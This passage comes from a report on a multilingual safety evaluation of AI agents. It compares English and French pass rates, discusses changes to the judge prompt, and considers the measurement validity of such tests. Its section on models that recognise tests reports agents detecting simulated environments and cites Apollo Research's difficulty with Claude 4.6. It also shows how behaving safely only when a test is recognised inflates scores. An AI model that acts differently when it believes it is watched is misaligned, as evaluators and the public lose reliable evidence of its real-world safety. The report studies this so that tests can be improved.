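Model A did better in English than in French, passing 60% of tasks against 51%, while Model B did better in French, passing 35% against 24%. (The section on Farsi gives Model A's English score as 57.1%, so the gap between its two scores may be six points instead of nine.) In French, the two models scored 44% and 45% on fraud, but on privacy Model A scored 57% and Model B 24%. The French team looked for types of task that a model would refuse in one language and accept in the other, and found no clear pattern.

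With 156 tasks, Model A's French score has a 95% Wilson interval of about 43% to 59%, and its English score of 60% has one of about 52% to 67%. Because the intervals overlap and each score comes from a single run, these totals are weak evidence that the model is less safe in French.

France also tried different instructions for the model acting as judge. The original instructions told the judge to identify the type of task and then choose an outcome. The organisers already knew the type, and a judge that got it wrong could then misjudge the outcome, so France asked only for the outcome. It also asked the judge whether any tool had failed, so that evaluators could calculate how often an agent used its tools successfully. This would help separate agents that behave safely from those that are merely incompetent. France ran the full set of tasks on a model it hosted itself, as a proof of concept.

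The French team mainly learned that a single pass rate for all three kinds of task is extremely hard to interpret, because a pass means something different in each. This is very close to Delaborde's question about units, but neither report describes her role. She could have designed the French variation, annotated answers or supervised the people who did. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each institute's role and found that the leading institutes also ran the models. France was one of the few others that ran its own tests or variations in the agent exercise.

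In a separate part of the exercise, on cybersecurity, most of the test settings examined made little difference to agents' scores on hacking challenges.

### Models that recognise tests

Some agents noticed that their surroundings were simulated. In the English tests, Seah and colleagues counted at least two cases for Model A and five for Model B. One agent invented personal data as requested, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically". Unrealistic tools caused much of this, but not all.

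This is a serious problem for Delaborde's approach, because metrology normally assumes that measuring an object does not change its behaviour. Suppose that a model recognises half of the cases in a test as test cases and behaves safely in 95% of those, but in only 75% of the cases it takes to be real. Its score will be 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 75% = 85%, although its rate in real use is 75%. More cases of the same kind would narrow the interval around 85%, and the result could be repeatable and reproducible in other laboratories, but the score would still be ten points too high.

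The evidence had become stronger by 2026. Bengio and colleagues conclude that some tests have already become less valid because models can detect that they are being evaluated. They cite the evaluation company Apollo Research, which tested Anthropic's model Claude 4.6. The model's output mentioned being tested so often that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of its alignment. Counting such mentions does not show how common the problem is, since a model may detect a test without mentioning it in its output.

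Bengio and colleagues suggest removing cues that reveal a system is being tested, designing tests that are harder to game, watching for suspicious behaviour during tests, and building controls that would be hard for future systems to evade. Seah and colleagues likewise recommend more realistic tasks and tools, such as a simulated GitHub that accepts the same search commands as the real one.

No reply from Delaborde is known, and her slides from 2024 and 2025 do not mention the problem. It would fit under her question about which factors influence a result. An evaluator could vary the cues, as one would vary the lighting in a camera test, by running the same tasks with more and fewer of them. If the scores differ, the cues matter, but if they are the same, the model may be ignoring the cues or may have recognised both versions as tests.
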